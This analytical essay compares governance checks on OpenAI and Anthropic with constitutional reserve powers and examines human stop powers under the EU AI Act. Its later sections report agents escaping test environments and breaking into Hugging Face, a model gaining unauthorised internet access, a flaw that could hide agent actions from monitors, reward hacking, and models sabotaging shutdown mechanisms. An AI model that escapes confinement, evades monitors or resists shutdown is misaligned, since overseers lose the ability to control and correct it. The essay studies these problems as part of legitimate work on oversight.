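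On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo was the only old director who stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when the company also added three new directors.

### The outside review

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to examine the affair. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), the company published only a summary of the findings.

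According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the lawyers found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, but that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or an opportunity for Altman to respond. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

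The last finding is narrower than it may seem, because Toner complained, among other things, that the board had been given inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors who cannot trust what they are told about safety can do little to check it, even if they are not worried about a particular product. She and McCauley told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

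The dispute reached a jury in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. Toner repeated her account under oath (Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Other testimony attributed the board's decision to bad legal advice, but specialists consulted for Atkins's *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (2026) thought poor governance was a more likely cause. Asked in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again, Toner answered "of course" and added that if hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, "we're in pretty bad shape" (Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología*, 2026, in Spanish).

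### Who can remove whom at OpenAI now

Investors balked at the board's control after the 2023 crisis, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, and OpenAI planned to end it. The plan met strong opposition and scrutiny from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. A compromise in October 2025 left the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a business whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit.

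Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and may remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change that would end its right to appoint them. Neither side can terminate the agreement alone.

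The notice period resembles the delay that Ken Parish proposed for recalls. It runs before the change takes effect, whereas the notice owed to American inspectors general did not in practice. It protects the Foundation's powers but not the directors who use them, because the memorandum neither gives them a fixed term nor limits the grounds for removing them.

Other shareholders can also act against the company's directors. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation then held about 26 per cent of the shares. If every share carried one vote, the other shareholders could have reached two-thirds without it, but only if holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining shares agreed.

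Dismissing Altman has also become harder. Since October 2025 it has required two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit board, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites court documents. The new rule would not have saved him in 2023, because all three outside directors voted against him. It matters more now that the board is larger. Recent accounts of the two boards imply that there are eight non-employee directors, so any three could block a dismissal, and the six needed to approve one would be harder to assemble in secret than a smaller group.

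The overlap between the two boards may weaken the Foundation more than either voting rule. By the autumn of 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board, as *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website, points out. If the Foundation had to discipline the company's directors, those nine would be judging themselves. The Foundation's wealth, reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), also depends on the company. The restructuring promised the Foundation additional shares if the company's share value rose at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain fears will bias it towards speed.

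### The safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over what the company releases. Altman led it when the company created it in May 2024, Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. By September he had left and the committee had gained the power to stop releases, according to The Verge. Since the restructuring it has been a committee of the Foundation. It can halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would permit, and the company has agreed to give it an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

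An approval right gives the committee an advantage that a power to dismiss would not. A governor-general has to act before being recalled, while the committee can withhold its consent and make the company wait. Removing a reluctant member would not by itself produce an approval, because somebody would still have to appoint a more willing one. The attorney general must also receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

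The committee has used this power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked to delay two models and had caused other delays by requesting more information. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes his testimony and reports that he met no pushback. Kolter can evidently warn the company and keep his post, much as the governor-general who warned Malcolm Turnbull could. Neither example shows what would happen if the company or the prime minister were determined to go ahead.

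The same critics doubt that the committee gets enough information to use its power well. They found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Because the escape happened during testing, a power to stop releases might not have prevented it. The committee's rights may also cover testing, but the contract that defines them is not public.

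In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), to its board and the committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment met the memorandum's requirement for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. A company that wanted a compliant overseer would probably not have chosen him, but his fellow directors can still outvote him.

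### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect and remove a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. It chose Jay Kreps, a software executive, as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

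Anthropic selected the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the chief executive cannot end a trustee's service by refusing to renew it. The trustees can warn the company through the directors they elect or threaten to replace those directors. On paper, they are better protected than OpenAI's safety committee, because no majority of company insiders decides whether a trustee stays.

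A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change Anthropic's trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe because the structure was new and might work badly, and it is a reasonable precaution against trustees who answer to nobody. But shareholders would be most likely to use it when the trustees were costing them a great deal of money. The provision resembles the two-thirds rule in Solomon Islands, except that shareholders have a common financial interest, whereas members of parliament belong to rival parties.

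A stock-market listing changes who those shareholders are. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in the weekly newsletter *AI #195* that Anthropic's listing was due that day. If the failsafe survives the listing, many dispersed investors may find it harder to assemble a supermajority than a few large ones would. They may also put more pressure on the share price, and through it on the directors the trustees elect.

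### A pledge that the company withdrew

A company can withdraw its own promise without confronting anyone, whereas trustees and committee members have to be removed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

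Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer might do harm if others with weaker safeguards carried on. It also thought that no single company could achieve some of the safeguards needed for the most capable models. The first argument has force, because a careful company that stops has less influence over what its rivals build. But it applies whenever competition is close, which is when the pledge would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage and mattered most.

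The new policy relies on published plans and reports about risk, so Anthropic still promises to tell people about a danger but no longer promises to stop because of it. The policy had always let the board approve changes after consulting the trust, without needing its consent, so the earlier promise to stop was no more binding than Scullin's promise to Isaacs.

OpenAI's equivalent has weakened less openly. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, calls for the company to halt further development once a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability, until it has suitable safeguards. OpenAI intended to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain reports that it gave its Astra model a critical rating for cyberattack capabilities while the old text was still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a narrower document, written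 to comply with Californian and European rules, which omits the commitment to stop. OpenAI could be fined under California's AI safety law for breaking the narrower document, which gives that document firmer legal backing than the framework.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, after that summer's security incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

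An embedded evaluator could see problems before a model's release, including the kind of internal testing in which OpenAI's agents escaped. The company would still control the evaluator's access, however, and an evaluator who depends on that access has a reason to avoid a public quarrel. Three terms in the contract would matter most:

- whether the evaluator may publish a warning without the company's approval,
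- how much notice the company must give before it ends the arrangement, and
- whether the evaluator keeps access during the notice period.

OpenAI has started to carry out its promise. In November, Zvi referred to its "new somewhat embedded evaluators", which suggests they have less than full access. Anthropic's progress is harder to establish.

On 29 September six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Brockman signed for OpenAI and that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and there is little public evidence so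 far that it has changed how any of the companies chooses or keeps its auditors.

An auditor is usually called independent if it has no other stake in the client, even if the client can replace it. American law addresses this problem in financial auditing by making replacements public. A listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the outgoing auditor. A similar rule for safety auditors would still let companies dismiss a bad auditor, but would make it difficult to dismiss a critical one quietly.

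| Check | Who appoints it | Who can remove it | How fast | Can it give a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Its own directors | A majority of directors | At once | Yes, but it gave Altman none |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Foundation's board | Foundation's board | No minimum notice in the memorandum | Yes, and it has asked for delays |
| Directors of OpenAI Group PBC | Foundation | Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders | Shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in a year | Yes |
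| Anthropic's trustees | Existing trustees | Shareholders can change the trust by a supermajority | Once enough shareholders agree | Yes, through the directors they elect |
| Embedded evaluators | By agreement with the company | Company, unless the contract prevents it | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Auditors under the accord | Not legally prescribed | Not legally restricted | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

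### The case for company-appointed overseers

Company-appointed overseers can see things that outsiders cannot. Kolter may attend the company board's meetings and receives all the information its directors regularly share, plus any additional material on safety. He can ask for more data while a model is awaiting release. California's attorney general has a right to regular meetings, but no routine power to approve a model. His office began investigating the Hugging Face break-in after it happened, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, sent formal demands for documents in October, three months after the break-in.

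Another reason is that few people can judge whether a new model is dangerous, and many of them work or have worked for AI companies. Paul Christiano, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was one of Anthropic's first trustees before he joined the US government's AI safety institute. A rule that barred everyone with such connections would leave very few competent overseers.

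These advantages depend on the company's cooperation. The directors of 2023 had a legal right to oversee everything OpenAI did, but they learned about its most important product from social media. Its employees know more than any committee, but the company can dismiss them. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (October 2026) reported campaigners' alarm at claims that OpenAI had dismissed safety experts. The claims alone do not establish why those people left, but other employees may conclude that speaking up could lose them their jobs. OpenAI has had an anonymous reporting line since 2024, which helps only if the people who receive the reports are willing to act on them.

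Company-appointed overseers therefore seem most useful when the company wants to avoid a mistake and needs somebody with the standing to say "wait". Kolter's delays appear to be examples of this. Such overseers are less reliable when the chief executive has decided to go ahead and they depend on the chief executive's colleagues for information and their seats. Christiano, who now has one of those seats, wrote that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee could strengthen its position under that standard by publishing the dates of its two formal delays, its reasons for them and what the company changed before release.

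## Human overrides of AI systems that the operator controls

A human override is a person's power to stop, reverse or disregard what an AI system does. OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a model before its release, but a running system can do harm within minutes, before a committee could meet. Someone closer to the system therefore has to be able to step in. The operator, meaning the company that develops or runs the system, usually decides who has the power to override it and can take that power away.

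### The layers of control over a stop

The person watching the system holds the override. This might be an engineer following a training run, or a recruiter who can set aside an AI tool's ranking of job applicants. A manager assigned that person the task and can reassign it. The company controls the software, so it can raise the threshold for an alarm, narrow what the override covers, or remove it in an update. A regulator or court may be able to order a stop, but it normally depends on the company to carry it out.

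By August 2026, OpenAI had rules for when its own staff should pause an AI system's activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated monitors check what the company's more capable models do with software tools, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An engineer needs little courage to stop a run under this rule, because stopping is the default. But OpenAI wrote the rule and decides what counts as a serious breach, and it can change the rule or the definition.

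Several companies often control different parts of an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. A hospital using an agent might control the tools while the developer controls the model. If the developer stops the model, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Stopping the agent at any of the six places also does not undo payments it has made or messages it has sent.

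### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law requiring that people be able to stop some AI systems. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education or the administration of justice and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", as quoted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025).

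*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) states that the provider must enable an overseer, as far as is appropriate in each case, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

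Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the provider, although the bias arises among the deployer's staff.

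None of these duties applies yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, many AI agents will fall outside the stop-button rule, because most count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

The Act also gives public authorities some power, but none over the button itself. A national regulator can require a company to withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, within a deadline it sets of at most fifteen working days. A recall can include disabling the system. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover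 or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could remove a dangerous product from the market, but in a fast-moving emergency the employee at the button would have to act first.

### Whether the law protects the person who presses stop

Unlike the European rules on data protection officers, Articles 14 and 26 do not forbid a company from moving, disciplining or dismissing an overseer who stops its system. An overseer punished for doing so could argue that the company had never given them the "authority" that Article 26 requires. A regulator might agree and fine the company, but Article 26 does not entitle a dismissed overseer to get the job back.

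The EU AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. That would help an overseer who told a regulator that the stop button did not work. It is much less clear that the protection would help an overseer who pressed a working button and lost the company a day's business, since pressing a button is not a report. Employment law in some countries might protect that person.

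Some other industries have gone further than the AI Act. American workers may refuse work they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. California's rule specifies which worker may order a shutdown, whereas the AI Act lets the deployer choose the overseer and replace them with anyone else who is competent.

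Sterz and colleagues argue that effective overseers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Their table of sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight omits job security, though they don't claim the list is complete. Job security would affect intentions most directly. They discuss a recruiter who must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfairness, and an overseer who leaves a doubtful decision alone because reversing it means justifying the reversal in a report. An overseer who could lose the post for stopping a system against the operator's wishes has a stronger reason not to intervene.

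The EU AI Act will protect a system's stop function better than the person who operates it. Once Article 14 applies, a provider that removed the stop from a high-risk system without an adequate substitute would probably break the law, but a deployer might legally be able to replace a cautious overseer with a more relaxed one.

### The weakest link

Perez, a law professor in Israel, thinks human oversight is the wrong place to start. It "requires a human where the human is the weakest link", he writes. People tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, and their attention fades when they watch something that seldom needs them. He cites Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight and concluded that they justify the use of algorithms with a check people cannot perform. Even trained people with clear instructions often fail to stop when they should. Pilots are supposed to abandon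 an unstable landing approach and try again, but do so only about 3 per cent of the time.

Perez also describes a somewhat encouraging case. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that people near a stop button can respond much faster if they have been told what it is for.

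The AI Act places the legal duties on the provider and the deployer, who carry them out through the overseer. However, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) repeats a warning by the legal scholar Melanie Fink that overseers risk becoming a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically prevent. Such an overseer is in a worse position than a governor-general, with neither secure tenure nor much real control.

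Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic. They report mixed evidence, including cases where human operators caught errors by automated systems, and warn against giving up on oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective.

Perez would prefer some systems to stop themselves and only then call a person, as some aircraft controls already override the pilot. This would remove the problem of wandering attention and part of the problem of fear, since the overseer would not have to risk their job by stopping the system. But someone at the company would still set the threshold at which the sensor reacts. The pressure would shift from the overseer to that person, and few people outside the company would notice if they raised the threshold.

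A stop that interrupts less work is also less likely to attract that pressure. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that checking an agent's work afterwards is not enough when the agent can do something irreversible, such as making a payment, and the risk would be unacceptable. A person has to approve some steps in advance. The software should hold only the risky step and whatever depends on it while the rest of the work continues, so that approval doesn't become a bottleneck that tempts organisations to cut back on oversight.

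### Operators that stopped their own systems in 2026

Operators sometimes stop their own systems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and early evidence that the Astra model might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI said that tightening security had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

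In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it 11 days later, on 1 October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

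In February, Anthropic undid part of the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. In April, it froze some of the environments in which it trained its models. It disclosed neither action until the end of August. If Anthropic had decided to carry on in February, outsiders might never have learned that there had been a decision to make.

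OpenAI announced its pauses in the company's name, so it is unclear what part managers, the board or the safety committee played in the decisions. Nobody outside the company seems to have ordered them. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover systems in operation, and most of the others cover services or their use. None is aimed at model training. A court might have ordered a pause under more general law, but only after someone outside the company had learned enough to ask for one.

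Outsiders had more influence over models that were already public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the method at issue for bypassing its safeguards was narrow and already known. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method. That summer OpenAI also delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. The order to Anthropic was an export control and the request to OpenAI had no legal force, so neither relied on a law written for stopping AI.

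| Stop in 2026 | Who decided | What prompted it | Could an outsider have compelled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training rollback, February | Anthropic | Reward hacking | Unlikely, since nobody outside was told |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Anthropic, after a US government order | A way round the safeguards | Yes, the government did |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's capabilities | Not under any AI law Perez examined |
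| OpenAI's training pause, September | OpenAI | A model's unauthorised internet access | Not under any AI law Perez examined |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Internal safety tests | Perhaps, since governments have some power over releases |

OpenAI's power to stop its agents was of little use in July because it did not know that it needed to. Hugging Face detected and halted the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

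OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it prepared by having teams of agents attack its defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the groups it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

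Perez also studied some 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI, using two language models from different companies to classify them. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. That figure probably overstates how often operators fail to stop a system, because a timely stop prevents the harm and leaves no incident to record. The companies' announcements have the opposite bias, because companies can publish the pauses and leave out the times they carried on.

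The pauses are good evidence that an operator will stop a system that threatens the operator's own security or reputation. They are much weaker evidence of what happens when the operator wants to continue and an overseer does not. In the only two cases above where a company openly objected to a stop, the pressure came from the US government, and no employee or committee is known to have forced a stop.

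### How far the comparison with a governor-general goes

The operator of an AI system is like the government, the override is like a reserve power, and the person who holds the override is like the governor-general. The holder can act alone and immediately. The operator appoints the holder and can remove them, as a prime minister can have the monarch remove a governor-general. The two cases are most alike when the operator wants the system to keep running and the holder thinks it must stop.

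Most of the time the operator and the human overseer would agree about an override, because it mainly checks the AI system and not the company. A factory owner, for example, usually wants someone to stop a faulty machine. A governor-general who dismisses a prime minister removes the person in charge, but an overseer who stops an AI system leaves the company's managers in their posts, and they can restart the system and choose a new overseer.

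An overseer has little reason to stop an AI system without warning if the operator can reverse the stop the next morning. Suppose, in the earlier model of warning and surprise, that this reduces the value of a surprise from 6 to 2. A warning with a 30 per cent chance of gaining 10 is still worth at least 3, even if the operator is certain to remove the overseer who gives it. The exception is when the system is about to do something irreversible, such as sending a large payment, because a few minutes' delay may then be worth a great deal.

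Fear of removal is more likely to stop an overseer of an AI system from acting than a governor-general. A governor-general can end a government even if removed from office afterwards, while an overseer may risk a career to interrupt the system for one day.

A reserve power also depends on a person's judgement in a rare crisis, whereas engineers can build a stop into a machine and test it every week. Chemical plants have automatic shutdown systems, many of which move the plant to a safe state if power or a signal fails. Perez discusses proposals for AI processors that would similarly stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. Nobody has to be willing to trigger such a stop, so it would be credible as long as it worked and the operator expected it to. Regular use should also make a stop less dramatic and leave the person who triggers it less exposed.

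Recalling a governor-general would be front-page news, but an operator could remove a built-in stop by changing a line of code, and the change might never become public. In 2017, investigators found malicious software designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

The third difference is that the operator can remove the overseer without going through a monarch. A manager can reassign an overseer in a minute, with no private secretary to raise difficulties and no sovereign to ask for time. The nearest constitutional equivalent is the power to remove a president instantly, proposed in the Australian republic bill of 1999. But an overseer who speaks up does not risk embarrassing a monarch, as Kerr feared he would.

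An outside authority could serve as the missing third party. Perez proposes a power to order emergency stops from the companies that provide computing, connect agents to their tools, or host models. Each order would have to give reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and specify who may certify that the conditions for restarting have been met. The last requirement would matter most to an overseer, because the operator could no longer undo a stop on its own. But it would cover only stops ordered from outside, so the company could still reverse a stop made by an employee. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to suspend or shut down their systems after certain incidents. Congress has not passed it.

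### Whether the AI accepts the stop

Much of the theory about stopping AI assumes that a person has a working off switch and focuses on whether the AI would let them use it. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues, models an AI that aims to do whatever is best for a person but does not know how much the person would value an action it is considering. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

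Suppose, with invented numbers, that the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits, a person who knows what they want will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The AI therefore has its own reason not to disable the off switch.

The AI's reason to wait depends on its own uncertainty and on the person's judgement. An AI that already knew the value of the action would gain nothing by waiting. In the example, acting at once becomes the better choice if the person decides wrongly more than about 44 per cent of the time. If the AI is 80 per cent sure that the action is good, that limit falls to about 17 per cent. An inattentive overseer therefore makes more mistakes and also gives the AI less reason to wait.

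Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend this from one decision to a long series. At each step the AI chooses to act alone ("play") or defer ("ask"), while the person chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The person can change the AI's action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the person oversees. Both learn from experience when oversight is worthwhile.

Overman and Bayati's main result applies when the AI's and the person's incentives move together in a precise mathematical sense and asking for help lowers the AI's reward. If the AI then gains by acting alone more often, the person cannot be worse off. They leave it to the designer to set rewards and penalties that satisfy these conditions. They first tested the idea in a simple grid world, where an AI learned to ask for help near patches of lava and reached its goal without touching any. They then trained two language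 models on tasks with software tools and found fewer safety violations. One of the models played the human, so the experiment shows how a well-trained overseer could behave but not how a tired employee would.

Overman and Bayati deliberately designed their game so that nobody can force a stop on an AI that chooses to play. They wanted to study what would make an AI defer when forced intervention is impractical or impossible. The game is therefore a poor guide to cases where the AI resists being stopped, and experiments suggest that some models might resist. Perez cites a study of thirteen models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97 per cent of runs. Most of the models became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions instead of the user's message. The tests were artificial, and resistance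 was much rarer, at about 16 per cent, in a separate set of more realistic scenarios. Perez concludes that a stop should rely on controls outside the AI's reach, such as the passwords and permissions its program uses.

An operator could build an AI that always accepts a stop command, then choose not to issue one or remove the employee who would. A company might also protect its overseers well and still find that the system evades them. Perez describes a 2026 proposal by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer to avoid resistance to shutdown by building an AI whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak system could not achieve this goal and would do useful work instead, while one strong enough to escape control would shut itself down. Conitzer acknowledges that the scheme is safe only if developers then stop building stronger AI. That remains the company's decision.
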